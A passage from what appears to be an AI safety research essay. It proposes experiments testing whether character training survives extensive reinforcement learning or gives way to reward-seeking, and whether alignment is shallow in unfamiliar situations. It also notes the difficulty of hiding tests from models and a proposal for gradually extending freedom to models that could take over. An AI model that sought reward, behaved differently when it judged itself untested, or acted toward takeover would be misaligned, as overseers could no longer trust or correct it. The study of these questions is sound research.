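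Kutasov and colleagues tested character training with little training for success at other tasks, and Højmark and colleagues tested training for success without safety training. The most useful experiment would combine character training with extensive training for success. Researchers could give one copy of a pretrained predictor extensive character training and another copy none, then put both through the same long run of reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics. At intervals, they would use the invented documents to measure how far each copy sides with its grader.

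Replacement predicts that both copies will become more reward-seeking, perhaps at different speeds, while persistence predicts that the copy with character training will change little. When Anthropic had AI agents develop ways to correct alignment failures, it did not test whether the gains lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks either.

Suppose the copy with character training has an 80% chance of becoming much more reward-seeking under replacement, and a 10% chance under persistence. Seeing that increase would then provide three bits of evidence for replacement, and not seeing it would provide a little over two bits for persistence. Either outcome would be stronger evidence than any single result so far, as long as people stated their probabilities before the experiment.

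Researchers could also vary how often the grader makes mistakes. If reward-seeking grows only when graders reward unintended behavior, developers could slow it by improving their graders. If it grows just as fast with accurate graders, they would need another remedy.

Shallowness needs a different test, because a model could keep the same character throughout training and still fail in new situations. Researchers could apply the same safety training to a series of increasingly capable models, then compare how each model behaves in familiar and very unfamiliar situations. Shallowness predicts that the difference will grow with capability, while persistence predicts that it will stay about the same or shrink. The models must not be able to tell that they are being tested, which is getting harder to arrange.

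No safe experiment can include an AI that really could take over. Carlsmith suggests that developers hold a model's capability fixed while they test it thoroughly and then gradually give it more freedom, so that when it first has a real opportunity to do serious harm, it is at least the same model they tested.
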